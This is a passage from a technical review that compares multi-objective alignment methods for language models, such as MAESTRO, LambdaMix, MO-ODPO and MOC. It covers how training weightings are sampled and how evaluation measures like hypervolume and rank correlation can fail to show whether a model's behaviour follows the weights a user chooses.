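Lee and colleagues reached the opposite result a month earlier. They trained MAESTRO, which puts the weights in the prompt, and Panacea, which puts them in the parameters, on the same Llama-2-7B model. The table gives averages over five training runs on the BeaverTails questions. The model's score at each requested weighting is the weighted sum of its rewards. The *average weighted score* is the average of these scores over all the weightings, and the last column gives the lowest score.

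| Objectives | Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Worst weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | MAESTRO | **10.59** | **1.32** | **0.76** |
| | Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Humour and helpfulness | MAESTRO | **8.87** | **1.51** | **1.08** |
| | Panacea | 4.46 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The differences are many times larger than the variation between runs. On summarisation, where the objectives barely conflict, MAESTRO had the larger hypervolume, but Panacea had the higher average weighted score (0.67, compared with 0.60 for MAESTRO).

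### Why the two studies don't settle the question

Neither study compared LambdaMix with MAESTRO. Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with their own prompting baseline, and Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with their own version of Panacea, so both comparison methods may have performed below their best.

The prompting baseline in the LambdaMix study gave the model little information about the objectives. It added a line after the question listing the weights under labels such as "pku_helpfulness" and "ifeval_constraint", without explaining them. Lee and colleagues had found that omitting such descriptions narrows the range. On the rewriting task, the prompt also called for a "balanced operating point" at every setting, which contradicted any uneven weighting. LambdaMix received the same instruction, but its weights also acted on the parameters.

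The training settings differed too. Both studies used roughly 30,000 prompts or responses, so MAESTRO's success with prompting didn't depend on a much larger dataset. But MAESTRO used each batch of responses four times, while Karouzos and Aletras used each response once. MAESTRO's adapter had a rank of 64 instead of 8, and its learning rate (the size of each update) was ten times higher, although the rates are hard to compare directly because the adapters are scaled differently. Wang and colleagues had found that prompting needs much more training than parameter averaging before it responds to the weights, so light training may put prompting at a particular disadvantage.

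Panacea also did badly in the LambdaMix study, probably because it hardly trained. Its hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was only slightly above the untrained model's in all four cases, for example 0.691 compared with 0.685 on Qwen3.5-9B. In this version, the scale $s$ that controls the weights' influence started at zero. The default learning rate was one millionth, and with the optimizer that Karouzos and Aletras used, a parameter typically moves by no more than about that amount per update. If Panacea used the default, $s$ could have reached only about 0.0005 after 500 updates, so the weights would have had almost no effect.

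Lee and colleagues took more care with Panacea. They found no code that they could run in their set-up, so they wrote their own version and tried three learning rates spanning a factor of 100. Even so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the weights enter, because the two methods also choose weightings for training differently. Panacea draws them from a fixed distribution and MAESTRO does not, which could explain some of MAESTRO's lead.

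Results also vary widely within each approach. Like MAESTRO, MO-ODPO is a prompted method, but it barely responded to the weights when Lee and colleagues reproduced it. LambdaMix and Panacea both put the weights in adapters, yet LambdaMix's spans were more than twice as wide as Panacea's on every model that Karouzos and Aletras tested, and often more than ten times as wide. How a method trains the model seems to matter at least as much as where it puts the weights.

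A fair test would give both approaches the same starting model, the same weightings in training and the same number of trainable parameters. It would also describe the objectives in the prompt and tune the learning rate separately for each method. Until someone runs such a test, a developer can reasonably start with prompting, which is easier to build. Lee and colleagues also found that a model trained on one pair of objectives responded to another pair when they changed only the text. If the results barely change with the weights after a well-tuned run with clear descriptions, separate adapters are the obvious next thing to try. They add little memory, and the LambdaMix results show that they can work where a simple prompt fails.

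## Training on a spread of weightings

Prompted models and models with mixed parameters learn through the same training loop. Developers still have to decide how to turn the scores into an update and which weightings to train on. A poor choice of weightings can produce a model that gives nearly the same answers whatever weighting the user chooses.

### The loop

1. Draw a prompt from the dataset and a weighting from a chosen distribution, for example 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness.
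2. Give the model those weights, through its prompt or its parameters, and generate one or more responses.
3. Score each response on every objective. The reward models see the original prompt without the weights, so a request for less harmlessness can't change what counts as harmless.
4. Combine the scores using the weights from step 1.
5. Update the parameters so that responses with high combined scores become more likely under those weights.
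6. Start again with a new prompt and a new weighting.

Lee and colleagues draw a separate weighting for each of the 64 prompts in a batch. Karouzos and Aletras use one weighting for all 64 responses in an update, which consist of eight responses to each of eight prompts. Rewards-in-Context mostly avoids the loop because it trains the model to imitate responses already labelled with their scores.

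### Updating by reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning version, each response changes the parameters in proportion to how good it was:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w),\qquad \hat A=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\hat A_m$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and $\eta$ is the step size. The advantage $\hat A_m$ measures how far the response's score on objective $m$ exceeded the expected score.

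Suppose a response scores 1.5 points above expectation on helpfulness and 1 point below on harmlessness. At 80/20, its combined advantage is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, so training makes it more likely. At 20/80, the combined advantage is −0.5, so training makes the same response less likely. The model thus learns to adjust its behaviour to the weights.

The expected score has to depend on the weights, since a typical answer at 20/80 is less helpful than one at 80/20. MAESTRO learns a separate predictor for each objective, with the prompt and the weights as inputs. LambdaMix compares each response with the model's other responses to the same prompt at the same weights.

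The KL penalty may also need adjusting. A specialist for harmlessness receives the full harmlessness reward on every response. A model training on an even spread of two-objective weightings receives half of that reward on average, but still receives the full penalty for moving away from its starting point. Lee and colleagues show that, for a model that ignores its weights, dividing the penalty strength by the number of objectives restores the balance between reward and penalty. Reducing the strength from 0.2 to 0.1 improved MAESTRO's trade-offs on two objectives, but those runs also doubled the training program's target for total drift, which may explain some of the improvement.

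### Updating from preference pairs

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, replace the reinforcement learning step with a comparison. Their method, MO-ODPO, draws weights, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them before the prompt. The model then generates two responses. The reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one, $y^+$. Training lowers the usual DPO loss:

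$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x,w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x,w)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, $y^-$. No human compares the responses, and the pairs always come from the current model.

In this invented example, response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, while response B scores 0.4 and 0.7.

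| Weights (helpful/harmless) | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.78 | 0.46 | A |
| 50/50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| 40/60 | 0.54 | 0.58 | B |
| 20/80 | 0.42 | 0.64 | B |

The preference switches when the weight on helpfulness falls below about 44%. Other pairs switch at different weights, so training on many pairs can teach the model to change its responses gradually even though each label is binary.

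The loss uses only the order of the two scores, not the gap between them. A wins by 0.32 at 80/20 and by only 0.05 at 50/50, but both comparisons get equal weight at the start of training. This makes MO-ODPO less sensitive to extreme scores, but it also gives a narrow win due more to noise than to quality as much weight as a clear win.

COS-DPO, the method of Ren and colleagues, also draws random weights, but its labels never switch, because they come from existing human comparisons.

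### How MO-ODPO performed

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two tasks, using two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts, the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. For summaries of Reddit posts, the objectives were overall quality, which favoured full summaries, and factuality, which favoured short ones. The baselines were Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context, ODPO Soups and P-MORL. ODPO Soups merges specialist models that, like MO-ODPO, learn from pairs. P-MORL puts the weights in the prompt and trains by reinforcement learning.

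The training budgets were roughly equal. MO-ODPO and P-MORL made two passes over the data, and each specialist made one.

At 11 weightings, MO-ODPO's trade-offs dominated those of every baseline except ODPO Soups, which merges specialist models. ODPO Soups reached the highest score on each single objective and covered a very wide range, but its compromises between objectives were worse than MO-ODPO's. Gupta and colleagues think this is because each specialist did poorly on the objective it wasn't trained on.

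Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those from each baseline, at weightings of 80/20 and 20/80. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher, with the smallest lead over P-MORL. One prompt asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. At 80% helpfulness, P-MORL suggested making a fake résumé, while MO-ODPO advised against the plan and listed the risks. At 80% harmlessness, both refused, but only MO-ODPO mentioned the possible fine or prison sentence.

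P-MORL is the most informative baseline because it differs from MO-ODPO mainly in the update. MO-ODPO responded better to its weights, which favours updating on preference pairs. But Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce MO-ODPO after trying three learning rates, three weighting distributions and two values of $\beta$, while reinforcement learning worked well on the same model. They note that they trained an adapter, whereas the original study updated all the parameters of what they describe as a larger model. Neither form of update is clearly better on this evidence.

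MO-ODPO also needs enough training. On the summarisation task, its results were bunched together after one pass over the data but spread out considerably with more training. A developer who checks too early might wrongly conclude that the method has failed.

### Three ways to draw the weights

Most of these methods draw weightings from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter per objective. With two objectives, the probability density of a weighting is

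$$p(w_1,w_2)\;\propto\;w_1^{\alpha_1-1}\,w_2^{\alpha_2-1}$$

If the parameters are equal, their size determines where most of the draws fall.

| Parameters | Shape | One weight above 90% | Both weights between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Mass at the edges | 41% of draws | 13% of draws |
| (1, 1) | Uniform | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | Mass at the centre | 0.2% | 47% |

With the last setting, one objective would get more than 90% of the weight for only about 50 of 30,000 training prompts. Adding objectives makes extreme weightings rarer. With five objectives, even uniform sampling gives one of them more than 90% only once in 2,000 draws.

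### Why no fixed choice suits every pair

Wang and colleagues tried values of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 for the parameter that controls the spread of weightings when training CLP and its baselines to summarise Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. They observed that smaller values may improve control but may also make the trade-offs slightly worse. They call the 0.3 setting "narrow", but values below 1 put most of the training weightings near the edges, where at least one objective gets little weight. The models apparently learned to respond to the weights by training on these lopsided weightings.

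Gupta and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on Reddit summaries, where MO-ODPO's responses collapsed around a single trade-off with larger parameters. The effect reversed on helpfulness and harmlessness, where larger parameters gave better control and smaller ones produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. Their best settings were 0.7 for summaries and 1 for helpfulness and harmlessness.

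Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal with different objectives. Of the three settings in the table, the centre-heavy one, (5, 5), was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. In the second case, the range of its results narrowed sharply, and the edge-heavy setting restored it.

The difference may come from how strongly the objectives conflict. Refusing a risky question and answering it in full are very different behaviours, so a model can learn both from few examples and mainly needs training on compromises. If the objectives conflict less, the best answers at 45/55 and 55/45 may be almost identical, so a model trained only near the centre would learn little about varying its answers. This would fit Lee and colleagues' measurements, in which the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness disagreed the most and those for summaries the least.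 Nobody has tested this explanation directly, so a developer with a new pair of objectives should try at least two settings.

### Following a schedule

Random sampling isn't the only option. He and colleagues draw from a finite list of weightings. Karouzos and Aletras train LambdaMix on a fixed schedule with four target weightings: 100/0, 0/100, 50/50 and one random draw, which stays the same throughout training. The schedule cycles through the targets, and at update $s$ of 500 it uses

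$$w_m\;\propto\;a_m^{\,s/150}$$

where $a_m$ is the target's weight on objective $m$, with a tiny constant added to avoid zeros. At the first update the exponent is zero, so every target gives 50/50. The weightings then move outwards.

The weightings change quickly, and by update 30 the 100/0 target already gives about 98/2. From then on, about half the updates put nearly all the weight on one objective and a quarter use 50/50. Only the random target supplies anything in between. A random target of 70/30, for example, would give a 70/30 weighting at update 150 and about 94/6 at the end. LambdaMix therefore produced fairly smooth results across 11 weightings after training on very few intermediate ones. This probably works because LambdaMix averages adapters, which automatically gives intermediate settings for intermediate weights. A prompted model has to learn what "70%" means, so it may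 need a wider variety of weightings in training.

The schedule comes from *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (2024), which compares it with random sampling on MultiMNIST, an image-recognition task with two objectives. The model kept a valid Pareto front throughout training with the schedule, whereas the number of tested points on the front fluctuated with random sampling.

A training program can also adjust the distribution of weightings as it runs. *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning* (2024) describes a method that selects the most useful weightings from the previous pass and fits a mixture of Dirichlet distributions to them.

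### MAESTRO's moving distribution

MAESTRO instead shifts training towards the weightings where the model scores worst. Lee and colleagues justify this with an argument about averages. Suppose 90% of the weightings drawn in training belong to group A and 10% to group B. One model scores 5 on group A and 3 on group B, for an average of 4.8. A second scores 6 and 2, for an average of 5.6. Training for the highest average favours the second model, even though it scores lower on group B.

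MAESTRO's goal is the best average under the least favourable distribution:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb E_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_w(\pi_\theta)$ is the model's expected weighted sum when the user's weights are $w$. Lee and colleagues call the part that chooses $\alpha$ the *adversary*. It controls a distribution of weightings because training only on the worst one would be unstable as the worst one changed. Limits of 0.001 and 100 on each parameter stop the distribution from shrinking to a point.

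Each round of training has two stages. First, the model answers eight prompts under weightings from the current distribution, and the adversary updates $\alpha$. Then the model answers 64 prompts under weightings from the new distribution and learns from them by reinforcement learning. The adversary's update is

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i},\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-b)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb E[\log w_i]\big)$$

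where $R_j$ is the score of response $j$, $b$ is the average of the eight scores, and $w_{j,i}$ is the weight on objective $i$ for that response. The last bracket compares the logarithm of that weight with its expected value under the current distribution. It is positive if the draw gave objective $i$ an unusually large weight. If such draws tend to score above average, $g_i$ is positive and $\alpha_i$ falls, so later draws give that objective less weight.

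Take the starting parameters (1, 1), a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of (0.4, −0.4), which means that responses scored better when the first objective had more weight. The new parameters are

$$\alpha_1=1\times e^{-0.04}\approx0.96,\qquad \alpha_2=1\times e^{0.04}\approx1.04$$

The average weight on the first objective falls from 50% to 48%. Ten identical steps would change the parameters to (0.67, 1.49) and lower the average to 31%. One pass over 30,000 prompts takes about 470 rounds, so even small gradients add up if they keep the same sign.

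The update can also change how concentrated the distribution is. When both parameters are 1, the expected logarithm is −1, so the bracket for a 50/50 draw is log 0.5 + 1, or about 0.31, for both objectives. If balanced draws score badly, both gradients tend to be negative, so both parameters rise and more of the training moves to the centre.

The scores $R_j$ are smoothed ranks between 0 and 1, because with raw rewards an objective with a large scale would dominate the update. MAESTRO ranks each response against the other seven on each objective, then applies the weights. The language model still trains on raw rewards. When Lee and colleagues replaced the ranks with rewards rescaled to a fixed range, the results barely changed, so the ranks mainly help developers who don't know the range in advance.

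### Main results and ablation

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five baselines (MORLHF, Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea) on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and Reddit summaries. For the first two, which are assistant datasets, the objectives were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, mostly in pairs. The table gives averages over five runs for every method except MORLHF, which MAESTRO matched or beat in the plotted results. The first two tasks in the table use BeaverTails prompts. "Worst" is a method's weighted score at the weighting where it did worst.

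| Method | Harmless/helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Humour/helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Summaries: hypervolume | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **0.76** | **8.87** | **1.08** | **1.48** | −0.28 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | **−0.18** |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
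| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |

The method was designed to improve the worst score, and on the BeaverTails tasks the improvement is large. On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups are effectively tied on hypervolume, and Bone Soups has the better worst score. The two rewards barely conflict on summaries, so the adversary could make little difference.

Bone Soups might have done better if Lee and colleagues had used its full method. They left out the extrapolation step, which lets it serve users who want only one objective, because the published code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set.

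These comparisons are between entire methods, so they don't isolate the adversary's contribution. Lee and colleagues tested that in an ablation on HH-RLHF, replacing MAESTRO's adversary with each of the three fixed distributions, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). For harmlessness and helpfulness, the full method covered the same range as (5, 5), the best fixed setting, with a modestly better trade-off at every point. For humour and helpfulness, its lead was much larger, and none of the fixed settings covered the range well.

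The adversary therefore seems to help, and it saves the developer from searching over settings, but it's less clear why it helps. All three fixed distributions treat the objectives equally, while the adversary can favour one of them, so a fixed distribution that favours one objective might do as well. Training a new model with the distribution fixed at the adversary's final one could test this.

### Badly trained or inherently hard?

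A low weighted score can mean that the model needs more practice at that weighting, or that no model could do much better. On the quarter-circle front $r_1^2+r_2^2=100$, a perfect model scores 10 when all the weight is on one objective but only 7.1 at 50/50. In the first case, it can give up the other objective entirely without lowering its weighted score, while at 50/50 it has to compromise. The hunting example follows the same pattern, with best possible scores of 3, 2 and 3.

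MAESTRO's adversary would therefore move towards the centre even if the model had nothing left to learn there. Using ranks doesn't prevent this, because a balanced response tends to rank in the middle on both objectives, while a one-sided response ranks near the top on the only objective that counts. Lee and colleagues report that scores at the two ends were far above those near the centre, and conclude that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts between objectives. That may be true, but a perfectly trained model would produce the same pattern. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their ablation, where training mostly at the centre was the worst fixed choice for humour and helpfulness.

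A better guide is the gap between the model's score and the best achievable score at the same weighting. Suppose a model scores 6 at one weighting, where the best possible score is 6.2, and 8 at another, where the best possible is 9.5. The gap is larger at the second weighting, where the model can still gain 1.5 points. Choosing the weighting with the lowest score would instead train the model on the first, where it can gain only 0.2.

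In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) base a method for game-playing and robot-style agents on this gap, which they call the *utility loss*. Their agent keeps a library of policies and uses the best one for the current weights. The largest gap always occurs at a *corner weight*, either an end of the range or a point where the best policy in the library changes, so the method only has to check a few weights. If the library held only answers 1 and 3 from the hunting example, the corner between them would be at 50/50, where both answers score 1.5 and the missing answer 2 scores 2.

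In practice, nobody knows the best achievable score before training, so Alegre and colleagues use a guaranteed improvement instead. At each step, an agent can take the action with the highest rating from any stored policy under the current weights. This combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy. The method trains next at the corner weight where the combined policy improves most on the best stored one. It needs a prediction of future reward for every action, which would be much harder to obtain for a language model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens.

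Lee and colleagues describe their signal as a heuristic. They also show that if one model could reach the optimum at every weighting, it would be optimal under any sampling distribution. An adversary that picked unhelpful weightings would then waste training without changing the goal. Real models have limited training and capacity, so extra training on a weighting that can't improve may leave less for one that can.

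A developer can check a suspicious weighting by training a separate model for it. If the separate model scores clearly higher, the shared model has room to improve. If it doesn't, the weighting is probably hard, although both models could have fallen short of the optimum. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, one such run takes about as much compute as training MAESTRO, so it makes sense to check only the one or two weightings that matter most to users.

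## Measuring whether behaviour follows the weights

As in the hunting example, a model can earn a high weighted score while giving the same answer at every setting. A test therefore has to measure both the quality of the results and whether they change in the direction the user asked for. Most papers measure only quality, using tools from the wider field of multi-objective optimization, and a model that nobody can adjust may score very well on these measures.

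### Four common measures

To test a model, researchers run it at several weightings and average its scores over many prompts or games. Each weighting gives one point, with a coordinate for each objective. Four measures are common:

- *Hypervolume* is the area (or volume, with three or more objectives) of score combinations that the points match or beat, starting from a fixed reference point.
- *Sparsity* is the average squared gap between neighbouring scores, added up over the objectives. Researchers usually prefer low values, because small gaps give users a finer choice.
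- *Expected utility* is the average, over all weightings, of the highest weighted sum that any of the points offers.
- *Cosine similarity* compares the direction of the weights with the direction of the scores. It equals 1 when the scores are in the same proportions as the weights.

The last three have these formulas:

$$\mathrm{SP}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(s_{m,i+1}-s_{m,i}\big)^2,\qquad \mathrm{EU}=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_i\, w\cdot r_i\Big],\qquad \cos(w,r)=\frac{w\cdot r}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

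Here $n$ is the number of points, $s_{m,i}$ is the $i$-th lowest score on objective $m$, $r_i$ is the list of scores at point $i$, and $w\cdot r$ is the weighted sum.

Three invented models are each tested at weightings of 10/90, 50/50 and 90/10. The first scores (0.8, 0.8) at every weighting. The second scores (0.2, 0.9), then (0.5, 0.7), then (0.9, 0.2), so its behaviour follows the weights. The third produces the second model's scores in reverse order, so a user who puts most of the weight on the first objective gets a higher score on the second.

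With the reference point at (0, 0), the fixed model's hypervolume is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The obedient model's hypervolume is the sum of three strips, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.47.

| Measure | Fixed | Obedient | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | **0.64** | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | **0** | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Expected utility | **0.80** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum actually delivered | **0.80** | 0.75 | 0.38 |
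| Cosine similarity | 0.85 | **0.99** | 0.54 |

The fixed model has the best hypervolume, and most users would get better results from it, although they couldn't adjust it. Its weighted sum is 0.8 at every weighting, which the obedient model beats only when one objective has more than about 86% of the weight. Hypervolume is also the same for the obedient and backwards models, because the calculation uses only the points, not the weights that produced them.

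The choice of reference point can change the ranking. If it moves to (−1, −1), the fixed model's hypervolume is 3.24 and the obedient model's is 3.27. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add that hypervolume favours points in the middle of the range, and that calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives.

The fixed model scores well on sparsity because it has no gaps. The obedient and backwards models get the same expected utility because the formula picks the best point for each weighting, even though the backwards model itself picks the wrong one. The fourth row instead uses the score that the model delivers at the requested weighting. This separates the backwards model from the obedient one, but the fixed model still ranks first.

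Cosine similarity ranks these three models sensibly, although the fixed model still gets a fairly high 0.85. At 50/50, scores of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) get the same value, so it doesn't show which objective the model favoured. It also treats the weights as the share of the total score that each objective should get. On the straight front $r_1+r_2=10$, a model that maximizes the weighted sum at 60/40 correctly chooses (10, 0), but its cosine similarity is only 0.83, compared with 1 for (6, 4).

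A model that ignores user-chosen weights can still score a higher hypervolume than models conditioned on them. When Karouzos and Aletras trained Qwen3-4B for helpfulness and harmlessness, DynamicRW, which produces a single model with no adjustable objective weights, reached a hypervolume of 0.728. Three of the conditioned methods they tested scored between 0.527 and 0.633.

### Measures of tracking

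De las Heras Molins and colleagues define *controllability* as the degree to which changes in the weights produce the desired changes in behaviour. They propose measuring it with a rank correlation, calculated separately for each objective. The tester ranks the weightings by the weight on that objective, ranks them again by the score on it, and compares the two rankings. There are two standard formulas, Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$:

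$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{N_c-N_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of weighting $i$, $N_c$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $N_d$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. The formula for $\rho$ assumes no ties. Both $\rho$ and $\tau$ run from −1 to 1. If five increasing weights give scores of 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, then $\rho$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.8. Spearman's $\rho$ penalizes a result more heavily the further it is from its expected rank.

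In the invented example, the obedient model has a correlation of 1 on both objectives and the backwards model has −1. The fixed model's correlation is undefined because its scores never vary. Rank correlation ignores how much the scores change. Scores of 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 give a correlation of 1, but no user would notice the difference. The span, which is the gap between the highest and lowest mean score, measures the size of the change.

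Reversals, the steps at which an objective's weight rises but its score falls, also need to be reported with a span. Neither the fixed model nor the obedient model has any reversals, but the fixed model has a span of zero and the obedient model has spans of 0.7. The backwards model has the same spans as the obedient model but reverses at every step.

None of these measures shows whether some users get poor results, so the lowest weighted sum delivered at any weighting is also worth reporting. In the example, this minimum is 0.80 for the fixed model, 0.60 for the obedient one and 0.27 for the backwards one. MAESTRO's clearest gains over other methods were on this measure.

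With three or more objectives, even a model that perfectly maximizes the weighted sum can have a rank correlation below 1. Suppose only two answers exist, scoring (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) on objectives A, B and C. At weights of 20/0/80, the first answer is best, and its score on A is 10. At 30/70/0, the second is best, and its score on A is 0. The score on A fell as its weight rose, even though the model chose correctly both times. The tester can avoid this by raising one weight while keeping the others in fixed proportions to each other. A perfect model's score on the objective with the rising weight then never falls.

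In tests on simulated city-planning tasks, *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a new agent design raised hypervolume substantially, but it also found a trade-off between covering more of the front and following the weight on each objective. Besides hypervolume, the benchmark reports two measures: an ordering score, based on the correlation between weights and results, and the proportion of results that no other result dominates.

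### Three games and two agents that cannot see the weights

In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the common measures can pick out an adjustable agent when the alternatives are not adjustable at all. They used three video games, each with three objectives:

- In **MOBA**, a simplified battle arena game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The objectives are avoiding death, gaining experience and destroying towers.
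- In **Snake**, many snakes share one grid. The objectives are eating food, eating the remains of other snakes and avoiding collisions.
- In **Tetris**, the objectives are dropping pieces quickly, clearing several lines at once and rotating pieces.

The adjustable agent, MOPPO, extends proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and receives the weights as input. One comparison agent trains in the same way, under changing weights, but does not receive them as input. The other is ordinary PPO with a single combined reward.

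De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained 30 agents of each kind on each game, with different random seeds. They tested them at 30 weightings spread evenly over the possible range, averaging over 4 to 2,048 episodes per weighting, depending on the game. The table gives sparsity in thousandths.

| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
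| MOBA | PPO | **1.330** | **0.4** | **2.307** | 0.788 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.345 | 0.6 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| | MOPPO | 0.365 | 7.2 | 1.690 | **0.848** |
| Snake | PPO | **1.168** | 0.5 | **1.990** | **0.783** |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.310 | **0.4** | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| | MOPPO | 1.021 | 8.8 | 1.971 | **0.783** |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 0.1 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.118 | **0.0** | 5.706 | 0.646 |
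| | MOPPO | **0.428** | 23.4 | **5.817** | **0.716** |

The adjustable agent had the highest hypervolume and expected utility only in Tetris. Its cosine similarity tied with PPO's for the best in Snake and was the best by a small margin in the other two games. Its sparsity was clearly the worst in all three games, because only its results spread out.

PPO's hypervolume in MOBA is close to the largest possible. De las Heras Molins and colleagues rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 across the agents and put the reference point 0.1 below the bottom of the range, so the maximum should be about 1.1³, or 1.331. PPO therefore came close to the best observed score on all three objectives at once, and a user would probably prefer it to MOPPO at almost any weighting. PPO's higher hypervolume correctly reflects better play, but it isn't evidence that users can control the agent's behaviour by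 changing the weights.

The rank correlations (Spearman's $\rho$) for the adjustable agent varied widely, even within one game.

| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.737 |
| | Avoiding death | 0.520 |
| | Destroying towers | 0.056 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.959 |
| | Eating food | −0.160 |
| | Eating remains | −0.655 |
| Tetris | Clearing several lines | 0.874 |
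| | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| | Rotating pieces | 0.695 |

With 30 weightings, an agent that ignored its weights would score between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of tests. By that standard, the weights on towers and food had no detectable effect. In Snake, one objective followed its weight almost perfectly while another moved in the opposite direction to its weight. An average over the three objectives would hide this difference. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design. The reward for eating remains is only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for food and a penalty of 1 for a collision, so it probably had little influence on training at most weightings.

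De las Heras Molins and colleagues report results for the best runs from each set of 30, selected by in-game performance and by return with all objectives weighted equally. Neither criterion measures how the agent responds to the weights, so the selection shouldn't inflate the correlations directly. But the study doesn't report how the correlations vary across runs, so it can't show how often training produces an adjustable agent. It also leaves the correlations blank for the two comparison agents, since their behaviour doesn't depend on the weights. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the common measures than for the new one.

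In a Tetris demonstration, the experimenters switched the weights halfway through a one-minute game, from an even split between quick drops and line clearing to 100% rotation. The agent began to rotate pieces much more often after a short lag, which they attribute to the memory in its network.

### When nearly every method scores 1.00

Rank correlation is less useful for comparing methods that all put their results in roughly the right order. He et al. used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare MOC with three other methods on Llama-2-7B, and also measured the average distance between each method's results.

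| Measure | Objectives | MOC | Rewarded Soups | MORLHF | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $\tau$ | Humour and helpfulness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Average distance | Humour and helpfulness | **1.439** | 1.005 | 1.057 | 1.260 |
| | Harmlessness and helpfulness | **1.600** | 1.015 | 1.110 | 1.363 |

He and colleagues conclude that MOC significantly outperforms all the baselines on $\tau$, but the table doesn't support that. Rewarded Soups ties with MOC on one pair of objectives. On the other, it scores 0.96, which corresponds to one misordered pair of results out of 55. The two methods do differ in the distances between their results, which are about 40% to 60% larger for MOC.

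MORLHF also scored 1.00 on both pairs, but its test was easier because it used five weightings instead of eleven. A random ordering of five results would be perfect once in 120 tries, compared with about once in 40 million for eleven. The five weightings are also 20 or 30 percentage points apart, so noise is less likely to swap the results of two neighbouring weightings.

In these two-objective tests, He and colleagues reduced each pair of scores to one angle, measured from the point (−2, −2), and correlated the angles with the weights, rather than correlating each objective's weight with its score. This method can count a step as correct even when the score the user wanted to raise has fallen. Suppose a user raises the weight on objective 1 and the result moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1.5). Both scores have fallen, but the second fell further, so the angle turns towards objective 1.

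The measure is more informative when control is poorer. In the MOC ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, $\tau$ fell from 0.96 to 0.56 without the penalty and to 0.02 with only the penalty. In a test with three objectives and a separate correlation for each, MOC scored 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour, while Rewards-in-Context scored 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43. As one objective's weight varied across the eleven weightings in that test, the other two weights didn't stay in fixed proportion to each other, so even a perfect model might not have scored 1.

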